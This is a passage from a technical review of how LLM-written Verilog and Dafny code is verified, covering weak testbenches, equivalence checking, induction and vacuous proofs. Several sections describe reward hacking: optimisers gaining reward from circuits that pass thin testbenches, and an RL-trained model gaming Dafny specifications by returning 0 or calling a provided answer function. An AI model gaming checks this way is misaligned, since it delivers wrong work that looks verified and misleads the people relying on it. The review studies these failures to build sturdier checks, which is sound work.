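| `square_wave` | 0 of 6 | 0.108 | 0.954 |
| `radix2_div` | reference fails its testbench | 0.011 | 0.973 |

All 46 audited designs also appear in Zhou and colleagues' table, and the three with a kill rate of zero are among the seven with the lowest cost ratios. If kill rates and savings were unrelated, the chance of all three falling in the lowest seven would be about 1 in 430. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the cut-off of seven was chosen after looking at the data, to include the third design, and there are only three designs.

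The adder shows this risk most clearly. Its only mutant inverts the sum, so an addition that should give 255 gives 0, yet the testbench passed it. If TTT-RTL's testbench has the same gap, a candidate could leave out most of the addition and still collect the full reward for its small size. The other three systems' adders were all less efficient than the reference. We would expect that if those systems wrote ordinary adders and never found the gap, but also if TTT-RTL's apparent saving comes from an error in how its adder was measured.

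The divider result is odder. Zhou and colleagues also simulate with Icarus Verilog. If their testbench and settings match the audit's, any design that passes must behave differently from the reference, at least on the inputs the reference gets wrong, and the ratio compares a circuit that passes with one that fails. A circuit that merely stored the answers to the tested divisions could use very little hardware, but the paper does not print this design's code or show that this happened.

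One innocent explanation is the timing tool's zero-delay readings, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, reduce the cost to area alone. If the optimised adder got such a reading and the reference did not, the ratio compares two different quantities and may be a poor measure of how much logic is left.

The kill rates are also weak evidence. The adder's zero comes from one mutant, although accepting an inverted sum is a serious failure by itself. All ten mutants of `edge_detect`, a circuit that signals when its input changes, are register-hold faults, so Bhadra concludes only that the testbench misses faults of that type. The evidence against the `square_wave` testbench is stronger because the six surviving mutants include two inverted outputs and a shifted comparison. The two papers may also have used different copies of the benchmark, and the audit's copy dates from July 2026.

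The pattern disappears outside these extremes. Bhadra gives kill rates for twelve other circuits, and across them the rank correlation between kill rate and cost ratio is about zero. The testbench for a serial-to-parallel converter killed only 31 per cent of its mutants, yet TTT-RTL saved just 22 per cent. The testbench for an 8-bit multiplier killed all of its mutants, and TTT-RTL saved 69 per cent. The twelve are not a random sample, because Bhadra mentions most of them because of timeouts or because they had only one type of fault. The kill rates of all 46 circuits are in a public repository, so the comparison could be extended to the full set.

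Even a complete comparison would only show which circuits to check for lost logic. Deciding whether a particular circuit lost any takes an equivalence check, which Zhou and colleagues did not run. They promise to publish all the generated Verilog, which such a check needs. An 8-bit adder could be tested on every input, since it has at most 131,072 input combinations, even with a carry input. The divider would first need a different reference design, because the current one gives wrong answers.

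GateTruth's scoring limits how much an optimiser can gain from such a gap. It gives zero to any design that fails a correctness check, and it stops rewarding savings once a design is 1.5 times better than the reference, averaged over area, delay and power. Any design that passes gets full marks if its product of area, delay and power is below about 30 per cent of the reference's, so an adder at 1.4 per cent scores no more than one at 29 per cent. Under TTT-RTL's reward, the first would score about 20 times as much as the second. The cap does not remove the incentive, since a broken design that passes can still score 100, while a correct copy of the reference scores 67.

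### Testbenches that pass almost anything that compiles

Tiny Tapeout is a programme that lets students, hobbyists and engineers put small designs on a shared chip. Each project normally includes tests from the circuit's own designers, whereas RTLLM's testbenches come from the research team that built the benchmark. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) turned Tiny Tapeout projects into 1,114 tasks. In each task, one module is removed from a design and a language model has to rewrite it from the surrounding code.

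They first tried scoring the answers with the projects' own testbenches. For three representative models, 95 to 97 per cent of the code that compiled also passed, so the testbenches could not usefully rank models. On the three other benchmarks they ran for comparison, including RTLLM and VerilogEval, much of the compiled code failed.

Low coverage and too few output checks may explain why. The median testbench reached about 67 per cent on a score that combines line, branch, condition, toggle and state coverage, and the median number of assertions, the statements that compare an output with an expected value, was one. Only about 26 per cent of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80 per cent coverage. Counting assertions is crude, as Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of outputs. But many of these testbenches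 clearly run a circuit without checking its outputs closely.

They then replaced the testbenches with an equivalence check against the original module. The best model on this measure, Qwen3-Coder, wrote code that compiled on 86.8 per cent of tasks and proved equivalent on 23.4 per cent. If 95 per cent of its compiling code passed the testbenches, as with the models in the first trial, then roughly seven in ten of its passes had no proof of equivalence. All eleven were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so the 23.4 per cent result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but the testbenches are weak whichever model is tested.

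Seven in ten is an upper estimate of the share that were wrong. The models had no specification, only the surrounding code, and a rewritten module may differ from the original only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends, in which case the whole project would still work. Ghorab and colleagues also tested the checking script by comparing each original module with itself, and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks where it worked without adjustment. Since it failed on so many identical modules, it may also fail to recognise some correct rewrites with a different structure.

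### How much coverage feedback helps

In *AutoVeriFix*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured how much testbenches can be improved, using mistakes that language models really make. In their system, one model reads the specification and writes a Python program that behaves as the circuit should, along with some test inputs. If those inputs execute less than 85 per cent of the program's lines, the system shows the model which lines and branches they missed and asks for more inputs. The Python program's outputs become the expected answers, and a second model writes the Verilog and repairs it until its outputs match them.

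Tan and colleagues report a false-positive rate, the share of designs that pass these generated tests but are wrong. For GPT-4 on RTLLM, the rate was 28.4 per cent with the model's initial tests and 7.60 per cent with coverage feedback. Across all four benchmark sets, GPT-4's rate fell from between 22 and 29 per cent to below 9 per cent, and GPT-3.5's fell from about 30 per cent to below 12 per cent. Both models are several generations old.

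The gain is consistent with the system measuring coverage on the Python program. The Verilog model cannot change that program, so deleting an untested branch from the circuit does not raise the measured coverage.

Some wrong designs still pass, which may be partly because some of the Python programs used as the standard are wrong. On RTLLM, 94 per cent of the programs were correct, so the tests compared about three of the 50 circuits with a faulty program. A Verilog design based on the same misreading of the specification passes every test, however many lines the inputs cover.

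The 7.60 per cent is probably also too low. Tan and colleagues appear to have judged which passing designs were correct by using the benchmarks' own testbenches, which caught 56.8 per cent of planted faults on RTLLM. Any wrong design that passed both sets of tests would count as correct. The two percentages cannot simply be multiplied together, because models' mistakes differ from planted faults, and many break a design so badly that it would fail any test.

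The rate, like any share of passing code that is wrong, also falls when the model improves, even if the tests stay the same. A kill rate avoids this problem because it measures the share of faults added to a correct design that the testbench detects, but those faults are artificial.

Newer benchmarks grade testbenches directly. *DVBench* (2026) has AI agents write testbenches, then measures how much of the design each testbench exercises and how many of ten planted faults it catches. Each testbench must also accept the correct design, because one that rejected everything would catch all ten faults. *VeriBugBench* (2026) runs each project's original testbench and a version with extra inputs from a language model, then compares the share of planted faults whose effects become visible at the outputs. This comparison measures the inputs but doesn't measure whether the testbench checks those outputs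 correctly. For example, the inverted sum in RTLLM's 8-bit adder appears at an output on every addition, but the testbench still passed it.

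## Equivalence checking against a trusted design

A testbench can miss a fault because someone has to choose its inputs and which outputs to compare. Equivalence checking removes both choices because a program determines whether any input could make a design's outputs differ from those of the reference.

### Turning two circuits into one question

The checker joins the designs into a single circuit that engineers call a miter. Both designs receive the same inputs, and extra logic sets one bit to 1 if their outputs disagree. For the saturating adder and the shortened version that returns 44 for 200 + 100, the miter looks like this:

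```verilog
module miter(input [7:0] a, b, output differ);
    wire [7:0] y1, y2;
    original  d1(.a(a), .b(b), .y(y1));
    shortened d2(.a(a), .b(b), .y(y2));
    assign differ = (y1 != y2);
endmodule
```

The adders are equivalent if no input can set `differ` to 1. The tool writes the miter as a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each wire and passes it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver sets one variable and works out which other values must follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it undoes earlier choices and records the cause so that it avoids the same contradiction later.

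Call the lowest eight bits of the sum s0 to s7, and the ninth bit c. Bit i of the original's output is 1 if s_i or c is 1, while the shortened adder outputs s_i alone. They disagree on bit i when c is 1 and s_i is 0, so

differ = c AND (NOT s0 OR NOT s1 OR … OR NOT s7)

The formula also contains the logic that computes c and the s bits from the operands. The solver might return the counterexample 200 and 100, where c is 1 and the other eight bits represent 44. An engineer can confirm it with one simulation. Every overflow is a counterexample because, when c is 1, the expression is false only if all eight lower bits are also 1. That would require a sum of 511, and the largest possible sum is 510.

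The same method proves that the mutant with `sum >= 255` in place of `sum > 255` is harmless. The mutant saturates when c is 1 or when s0 to s7 are all 1. Its bit i can differ from the original's only if c is 0, all eight lower bits are 1, and s_i is 0. The last two conditions contradict each other, so the solver finds no solution, which proves the two versions equivalent for all 65,536 pairs of operands. The argument doesn't depend on the operands' values, so it would be just as short for an adder with 64-bit inputs and 2^128 possible pairs.

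A short run of random tests would probably miss the designer's mistake, `sum > 256`, which gives a wrong answer only for the 255 pairs of operands that add up to exactly 256. The solver finds such a pair in a single query.

The shortened adder is acceptable if the rest of the chip never sends it an operand above 127. An engineer can add that assumption to the miter. With both operands below 128, c is always 0, so the solver proves the two adders equivalent. The thin testbench relied on the same assumption, but nobody had written it down. Adding it to the miter lets colleagues read and dispute it.

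### When the solver runs out of time

All known methods for satisfiability take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Equivalence checking can still be practical because the two designs usually have much in common. Checkers look for wires in one design that always carry the same value as a wire in the other, prove those matches, and use them in later proofs. This approach would suit the leading-zero unit that Zhou and colleagues optimised, since both versions have the same first stage and only the encoders need comparing.

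Equivalence checking is difficult for multipliers. A multiplier adds up many shifted copies of one operand, and two designs that add the copies in different orders have few internal values in common. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty and presents a system that uses a language model to recover readable RTL from a network of gates. The system proves that the RTL is equivalent to the gates in stages, verifying intermediate circuits separately. It recovered equivalent RTL for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest.

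A checker therefore needs three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, and unknown. Tang and colleagues point out that an earlier tool, WolFEx, returned "TRUE" when it ran out of time without finding a counterexample. Such a tool can certify a wrong design because the design is hard to analyse.

Other groups handle the unknown cases differently. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani et al., 2026) counts a timeout as a failure, so some correct designs may score as wrong. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) keeps inconclusive results separate from mismatches and first asks the model to write the design again.

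How timeouts are counted matters more when an optimiser uses the verdict. If a timeout counts as a pass, a search through thousands of candidates can end with a design that the solver cannot handle, much as it can end with one that the testbench does not cover. If a timeout counts as a failure, no wrong design gets through this way, but the search drifts towards candidates that closely resemble the original, because those are the easiest to prove equivalent.

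### Circuits with memory

The adder's output depends only on its current inputs. A circuit with registers also depends on what happened earlier, so the checker has to compare sequences. Chang and colleagues use a ten-bit counter that runs from 0 to 999 and then starts again:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset || q == 999) q <= 0;
    else                   q <= q + 1;
```

Suppose an optimiser deletes `|| q == 999`. This saves the logic that detects 999, but the counter now runs to 1023 before its ten bits overflow. After a reset, the two versions agree for 999 clock ticks. On the next tick, the original returns to 0 and the modified counter moves to 1000.

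The simplest way to check such a pair is to unroll it. The tool starts both designs in their reset state and makes one copy of the miter's logic for each clock tick, feeding the register values from each copy into the next. The result has no memory, so a SAT solver can look for any sequence of inputs that makes the outputs differ within the chosen number of ticks. When the two counters are unrolled for 50 ticks, the solver covers every input sequence of that length and finds no difference, because the fault takes 1,000 ticks to appear.

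*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab et al., 2025) checks model-written Verilog against a trusted design, using the open-source tool Yosys with 50 time steps. The paper describes this as proof for all possible inputs, which is right for circuits without registers. For circuits with registers, the check covers only the first 50 steps from a state where every register holds 0. Those steps contain at most about 25 clock ticks, because the script turns the clock into an ordinary input that must go from 0 to 1 for each tick.

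Induction can cover an unlimited number of ticks. The tool chooses a number k and proves two statements:

1. Starting from reset, the outputs agree for the first k ticks.
2. Whenever the outputs have agreed for k ticks in a row, they also agree on the next one.

Together these show that the outputs agree on ticks 1 to k, so also on tick k + 1 and every later tick. To prove statement 2, the solver can start from any register values, including ones the circuit never reaches in use. It can put 999 in both counters straight away, and then one moves to 0 and the other to 1000. The proof fails, so the faulty counter gets no certificate.

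Ghorab and colleagues use induction with k = 30 in *NotSoTiny*, and Bhadra uses k = 20 for the repair tasks in GateTruth. Ghorab and colleagues warn that faults which appear only after longer sequences may go undetected. That limit applies to unrolling the circuits for a fixed number of ticks, while a completed induction has a different limit. According to Yosys's documentation, its induction command shows only that two circuits will not diverge once they have agreed for k ticks. An engineer therefore needs other evidence, such as a simulation, that the circuits agree in the first 20 or 30 ticks after a reset.

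A small k also leaves some equivalent designs unproved. Suppose the rest of the chip uses only the pulse that the counter sends at 999. An engineer could replace the counter with one that starts at 999, counts down, and sends its pulse at 0. The two pulses always coincide. But the solver may start the first counter at 969 and the second at 500. Neither sends a pulse for 30 ticks, and then only the first does. This pair of values can never occur after a reset, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

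| Change to the counter | Behaviour | 50 steps from reset | Induction with k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the return to 0 at 999 | Wrong | No difference found | Not proved |
| Count down instead of up | Correct | No difference found | Not proved |

The verdicts are identical, so neither method alone distinguishes the broken counter from the correct one. An engineer can settle the second case by supplying the fact that the two counters always add up to 999. This holds after a reset, and each tick preserves it, because one counter goes up by 1 as the other goes down by 1, and both wrap round together. It also implies that the pulses coincide, so induction with this fact succeeds at k = 1.

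### Correct rewrites that a plain check rejects

The down-counter changes the state encoding, so its registers represent the same situation with different values from the original's. Engineers routinely make such changes to save power or area. Another reason Yubeaton and colleagues' script can reject them is that it starts every register at 0. At 0, the down-counter sends a pulse, while the original is at the start of its count.

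A plain check also fails when the latency changes. Engineers often split a long calculation with a row of registers so that the circuit can run at a faster clock. The circuit then does less work in each tick, and the answer arrives one tick later. A saturating adder altered this way still gives 255 for 200 + 100, but a miter that compares outputs tick by tick reports a mismatch. If the rest of the chip can accept the delay, the engineer can delay the reference's output by one tick before the comparison.

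Retiming moves registers from one side of some logic to the other without changing when the answer arrives. For example, an adder might store its two operands and add them on the next tick, or add them first and store the result. The first version needs 16 registers and the second needs 8, but their outputs agree on every tick. Induction can prove these two adders equivalent if the solver looks back one tick, so Bhadra's claim that induction cannot handle retiming is too broad. It is a fair warning, though, about circuits that feed their results back into themselves, such as a running total, where the proof needs a fact linking the registers of the two versions, like the one for the counters. Bhadra adds that his tool looks for matching points in the two designs, so renaming many registers can prevent it from proving that equivalent designs are equivalent.

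### Three repair tasks that no model completed

These limits affect the clearest test of optimisation under an equivalence check. GateTruth includes eight tasks in which an agent has to improve an existing design, and Bhadra put an equivalence check on three of them. In two, the agent has to make a circuit (a multiplier or a multiply-accumulate unit) fast enough for a tighter clock, and in the third it has to reduce the power a digital filter uses. The check stops after 60 seconds. Bhadra tried seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, which their developers have since replaced, and none met any of the three objectives.

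Most candidates that passed simulation also passed the equivalence check but then missed the physical target. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced a multiply-accumulate unit that the tool proved equivalent but that was 0.585 nanoseconds too slow. Models can therefore pass the check, and changed behaviour does not explain all their failures.

Two attempts by Opus, one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one by GPT-5 ended in a timeout. All four were on the two speed tasks, and three were on the multiplier, as expected, since multipliers are hard to prove equivalent. GateTruth stops at a timeout, so Bhadra never learned whether those designs met the clock target, and any of them might have been a solution.

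He also had no worked solution showing that an agent could satisfy both requirements at once. The changes that best speed up a circuit, such as retiming, are also hard to verify with his check. He therefore describes the objectives as "unsolved within that restricted move set", and the result supports no stronger claim. The models may have lacked the skill, or the check may have ruled out the designs that would have worked.

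A fourth task also asked for a physical improvement, a digital filter at least 30 per cent smaller. Opus cut the area by 45 per cent and the power by 63 per cent, although the filter became slower. This was the only physical objective for which Bhadra had not included an equivalence check, so the new filter had to pass only a testbench. He also found that his software had not enforced the rule against agents reading files outside the design folder. The saving may be entirely legitimate, because he started the agents from deliberately wasteful designs, but deleting logic helps most when the goal is to reduce area.

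### What the check finds in model-written hardware

Equivalence checks are more often used to grade code that a model writes from a description. Yubeaton and colleagues built a training set of about 20,000 examples from existing Verilog modules. For each module, a Gemini model wrote a question that the module would answer. DeepSeek-R1 answered with a new module, and Yosys compared it with the original.

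A human expert reviewed 100 of the results. Among 50 pairs that the check had accepted, the reviewer found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent. The 50 pairs that it had rejected were more revealing:

| What was wrong in the rejected pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The question misdescribed the original module | 33 |
| The new module did not follow the question | 8 |
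| Both | 9 |

In two-thirds of the rejections, the new code did what the question asked. For example, one original register resets on a clock tick, but the question described a reset that takes effect at once. The check correctly reported a difference, but a counterexample cannot show whether the fault is in the new code, the original design or the question's description.

The rejected pairs were useful for training. Yubeaton and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on accepted pairs and another on rejected ones, using DeepSeek's new module as the answer. The model trained on rejected pairs solved 82.8 per cent of a held-out benchmark at the first attempt, against 75.5 per cent for the other. Their matching questions and answers may not be the only reason, since the rejected modules were also longer and probably harder.

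Susan and colleagues asked nine models to write ten larger designs, with up to three attempts at each. They checked each candidate's interface, compilation, structure and completeness, and compared it with a trusted version only if it passed. Of the 90 combinations of model and design, 17 passed everything, 4 failed the equivalence check and 69 failed earlier. Unfinished or malformed code stopped these models much more often than subtle errors of behaviour did, and any of the four equivalence failures could have been a timeout.

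Equivalence checking does not measure a design's size. Claude's version of an industrial controller was equivalent to the reference but more than five times its size. GPT-5's version of a serial port, the UART 16550, passed and was 47 per cent smaller. That reduction may be real, but it depends on how many clock ticks the check covered. A 16550 holds each bit on the line for at least 16 ticks, so a byte with its start and stop bits takes at least 160. A check that unrolled the circuit for 30 or 50 ticks would not cover sending a single byte. The paper names Yosys as the tool but does not give the depth of the check.

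A counterexample can also help a model correct its own work. In Chang and colleagues' system, a model writes a specification for a circuit, then rebuilds the circuit from the specification alone. A checker compares the two circuits. For the counter above, a model wrote that the reset took effect immediately. The checker returned a counterexample in which the original held 10 and the rebuilt version had already gone to 0, and the model corrected its specification.

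The experiments tested six models on two benchmarks under three conditions: no feedback, only a pass or fail result, and full details of the mismatch. The score measures how often a stronger model could rebuild a circuit from the description that passed the benchmark's testbenches. Full details gave the best score, including ties, in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on VerilogEval, the score rose from 0.865 without feedback to 0.908 with only pass or fail and 0.940 with full details. On RTLLM, where the testbenches miss many planted faults, several of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

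Some researchers use a model to predict equivalence instead of proving it. For *DeepRTL2*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite modules, used Yosys to label whether each pair was equivalent, and trained a model to place equivalent designs close together in a numerical space. The distance between two designs could help engineers search a large library, but it is a poor basis for accepting an optimised design. Designs that behave differently can have nearly the same text, as the saturating adder and its shortened version do. Zheng and colleagues call the use of language models for equivalence checking "relatively immature", and report that most projects use a formal tool to decide equivalence.

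### How often simulation and proof disagree

The most direct way to measure a testbench's false positives would be to score the same designs by simulation and by proof and count the disagreements. None of the studies described here reports the rate of disagreement for a benchmark of model-written designs, though several come close.

Ghorab and colleagues used both tests and equivalence checking on the same tasks but report only totals. The totals suggest that most of the code that passed the tests was not proven equivalent, but they don't show how much of the unproven code was wrong.

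Ping and colleagues' experiment on circuit optimisers is smaller but cleaner, because they ran an equivalence check on final designs that had already passed simulation. A tenth of REvolution's designs failed, but with only 40 circuits the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent. That rate also applies only to designs that a search had already selected.

Collini and colleagues tested 18 models on two benchmarks: VerilogEval, which checks code by simulation, and VeriThoughts, which checks it by proof. The benchmarks set different tasks, so their scores can't be compared. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.6 per cent on VeriThoughts and 74.4 per cent on VerilogEval in Yubeaton and colleagues' own tests. It scored higher under proof, the stricter method, presumably because the VeriThoughts questions were easier.

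*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) applies both methods to one of its benchmarks, ChipVerilog, and accepts a candidate only if it passes both. This is a sensible grading rule, but the resulting score doesn't show how many candidates passed one method and failed the other. Yubeaton and colleagues proposed running their check on VerilogEval to see how the benchmark's results would change. That would supply the missing number, because VerilogEval has a reference solution for every task.

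### The same idea in software

Programmers used tests and proof together before language models wrote code. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken, 2013) introduced STOKE, which makes random changes to a short piece of machine code to look for a faster version. Proving equivalence after every change would be too slow, so STOKE runs each candidate on a small set of test inputs and favours those whose outputs are close to the original's. When a candidate passes all the tests, a solver tries to prove it equivalent to the original. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests and continues searching.

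STOKE can use a weak test suite to guide its search because the tests don't decide the result. Its code sometimes beat the best output of standard compilers, and in one case used a different algorithm. Its proofs covered only code without loops, which runs a fixed sequence of instructions and so behaves like a circuit without registers.

With loops and unlimited memory, no method can decide equivalence in every case. Take any program P and any input x, and write two more programs:

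```python
def f():
    run(P, x)
    return 1

def g():
    return 1
```

The function `g` always returns 1, while `f` returns 1 if P eventually stops on x and otherwise never returns. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when P stops on x. A tool that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Real tools may still prove many particular pairs equivalent, but every tool must sometimes fail to answer.

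This result does not apply to circuits, because they have a fixed number of registers. The two counters have ten bits each, so together they can hold at most 2^20 combinations of values, or about a million. The shortest route from reset to a disagreement never visits the same combination twice, so if the counters can disagree, they can do so within about a million ticks. Unrolling that far would show whether they ever disagree. Two circuits with 64 register bits each can hold 2^128 combinations, which is too many ticks to unroll in practice.

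### When the reference is wrong or missing

An equivalence check treats the reference as correct by definition, even when it is faulty. Bhadra saw wrong quotients from RTLLM's divider, `radix2_div`. If a fault in the reference design caused them, a checker would certify any rewrite that returned the same quotients and reject a divider that worked. With the Pentium's divider as the reference, it would likewise certify any rewrite that kept the faulty table entries.

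Optimisation is still the most favourable case, because the original design can always serve as the reference. A successful check then guarantees that the rewrite introduced no new faults in the clock ticks the proof covered. Engineers can look for old faults separately.

Grading a model on known designs is less reliable because the model can pass the check by reproducing a published circuit from memory. Susan and colleagues used public designs because they needed trusted references, and they acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training.

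A new circuit has no earlier version to compare with, but engineers sometimes have a software model of its behaviour, written in a language such as C. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses these software models to guide language models in writing RTL and then to check the result. It produced designs of more than 1,000 lines, though the circuits were typically larger or slower than engineers' own. The paper reports that few well-maintained open-source tools can compare C with RTL.

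The software model also has to be right. An equivalence proof will not reveal a misreading that the model shares with the RTL, just as the tests that Tan and colleagues took from their Python programs did not. For the saturating adder, a model and a circuit that both wrap round to 44 would pass, because neither includes the requirement to stop at 255.

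## Formal proof when no trusted design exists

An equivalence check needs a trusted design, and most requests for code ask for something new. An engineer can still use formal methods by writing down properties that every correct design must have and asking a solver to prove them for all inputs. For the saturating adder, two lines are enough:

```verilog
if (a + b > 255)  assert (y == 255);
if (a + b <= 255) assert (y == a + b);
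```

Engineers call such statements assertions. The solver searches for operands that make an assertion false, as it did with the miter. For the shortened adder, it might return 200 and 100. If no such operands exist, the adder is correct on all 65,536 inputs.

In a circuit with registers, a property has to hold in every state the circuit can reach. Neither a 50-step check nor induction could distinguish the counter that no longer returned to 0 after 999 from a correct one that counted down. The assertion `q <= 999` does distinguish them. If q is at most 999, a correct counter's next value is too, whether it counts up or down, so induction succeeds at k = 1. The faulty counter goes from 999 to 1000, so the proof fails. But a counter stuck at 0 also satisfies the assertion, so proving it doesn't show that the counter is correct.

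Software verifiers work in much the same way. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification consists of preconditions, which the caller must guarantee, and postconditions, which the code must guarantee in return:

```dafny
method Add(a: int, b: int) returns (y: int)
  requires 0 <= a <= 255 && 0 <= b <= 255
  ensures y == if a + b > 255 then 255 else a + b
```

Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas called proof obligations, which a solver tries to prove. Verus does this for Rust and Nagini for Python. Lean is a proof assistant in which a person or a model writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

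### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A proof covers only the stated properties, under the stated assumptions. A property holds vacuously if its condition can never occur. Here an engineer has stored the sum in eight bits by mistake:

```verilog
wire [7:0] s = a + b;
always @* if (s > 255) assert (y == 255);
```

An eight-bit value never exceeds 255, so the assertion never applies, and any circuit at all satisfies it.

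An assumption can exclude the inputs that matter:

```verilog
assume (a < 128 && b < 128);
assert (y == (a + b > 255 ? 255 : a + b));
```

The assertion covers the whole requirement, but the shortened adder still passes because the proof assumes the operands are small. The adder also passed the miter check under this assumption. The proof does not show that the rest of the chip keeps the operands small.

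A specification can also be true of every correct design and still too weak to rule out a trivial one:

```verilog
assign y = 255;
always @* assert (y >= a && y >= b);
```

A saturating adder's output is never below either operand. An assertion of this property would reject the shortened adder, whose output is below both operands whenever it overflows. But a circuit that always outputs 255 also satisfies the assertion and needs no gates, so an optimiser could not find a smaller one.

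Engineers guard against vacuity by having the solver search for an input that makes a property's condition true. No input makes `s > 255` true, so this search exposes the eight-bit mistake. Searching for any input that overflows would expose the assumption that rules out all overflows. Neither search exposes the constant circuit. To catch that, an engineer can write a few wrong designs, as in mutation testing, and check whether the properties reject them.

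Verification languages let a programmer mark a statement to be accepted without proof, which is useful while work is unfinished. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software repositories in Lean, rejects proofs that depend on axioms the agent added. Its grader also checks for code where the proof is about one function but the compiled program runs another.

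### Assertions written by a model

If a language model writes the properties, any mistakes in them become part of the standard the code is checked against. Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, had GPT-4o write assertions for six small circuits, each with one planted bug, and then repair each circuit until the assertions held. A repair counted only if the solver proved every assertion and reached every situation the properties named. The system had up to ten rounds per attempt and, for most circuits, five attempts.

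The system repaired one circuit reliably, an arithmetic unit in which the model changed a single `&` to `|`. All attempts on the other five failed, but not always because the repair was wrong. The eight-bit counter was correct, and the solver proved every assertion about it. But the counter needs at least 256 clock cycles to reach 255 and wrap round, and the solver checked fewer, so the system rejected the proof as vacuous. Another request described a circuit that lets its users take turns, which requires memory, but the module was declared to have none. The model wrote properties that matched the request, but no module without memory could satisfy them.

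Tran also got a false pass when he first attached the assertions with Verilog's `bind` command. Yosys dropped them and reported only that it had removed an unused module, so the solver had nothing to disprove and passed a design with a known bug. When he placed the same assertions directly in the design, the solver found a counterexample. Results from six circuits and a model several generations old are weak evidence of how often models succeed today, but a newer model would not stop Yosys from dropping the assertions.

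Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, measured how often a current model's assertions are right. They planted 564 bugs in four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with mature testbenches, and the test suite they ran missed 241 of them. The team removed duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never exercised and cases its tools could not handle, which left 68. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for contradictions between the simulation records and the documentation and turned them into assertions. An assertion qualified only if it failed on the faulty design, held on the original, and its condition could occur in the original.

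Of 167 assertions, 71 qualified, and together they exposed 41 of the 68 bugs. Another 86 failed on the original design too, so the researchers discarded them as false alarms. Most of these followed documentation that does not match the chip. All 31 false alarms on one block, a pattern generator, came from a sentence in its manual that equates disabling a channel with a reset, whereas the circuit can keep the channel running. A solver can show that the manual and the circuit disagree, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

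That filter needs a trusted original, which a new design lacks. Without the filter, an engineer might have had to read as many as 157 failing assertions to find the 71 good ones. Working from the documentation alone, the model caught only 11 of the 68 bugs, though in that comparison it had one attempt per design rather than one per bug.

*VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that writes and repairs circuits. Its assertions and proofs are based on a model's interpretation of the request, so the system uses them only as debugging hints, and a design must still pass a trusted testbench.

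In *CktFormalizer* (2026), Xiong, Han and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write circuits in Lean, which rejects errors such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. Lean would accept the shortened adder, since its inputs and output all have eight bits. A divider and a memory in the study passed these checks but failed simulation.

The model also had to prove, for 30 VerilogEval problems, that its circuit matched a formal specification. Lean accepted 16 proofs when the model wrote everything in one go, and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to prove. In the first case, the model wrote both the specification and the circuit, and half the designs passed simulation. If that means 15 of the same 30, at least one design had an accepted proof but failed its testbench. The proofs cover only the Lean source, so the researchers separately tested the SystemVerilog that another program generates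 from it.

### Training a model against a verifier

In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs for programming problems. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, but 0 if it changed the specification or used `assume false`. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

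Part of that gain came from gaming the specifications. One problem's only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another's specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The check for altered specifications could not catch these tricks because the model had not changed the specifications. Tan looked for them in only five logged problems, which is enough to show how the gaming worked but not how common it was.

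To clean the data, he had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on whether the specification matched the problem, whether it gave away the answer and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from APPS, the collection behind the first training run. On the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter removed easy problems as well as badly specified ones, and nobody checked the ratings by hand, so gaming accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

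A model that writes its own specification has even more room to game the verifier. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing code, and gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`, because an empty specification that verifies could otherwise outscore a useful one that does not. *Re:Form* (2025) counts a specification as better if it has weaker preconditions and stronger postconditions, so that it covers more inputs and guarantees more about the output. By this rule, the adder's full two-line specification is better than `y >= a && y >= b`. The rule needs reference specifications to compare against, though, and *Re:Form* uses ones that Claude wrote.

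In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix the specification in advance and penalise tampering. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. If the model assumes what it should prove, it scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

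They trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The share of held-out tasks on which it wrote both correct code and a proof rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. The share of submissions that failed the audit for tampering fell to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4 per cent on SWE-Proof, which pairs real bug reports with formal specifications for Nagini.

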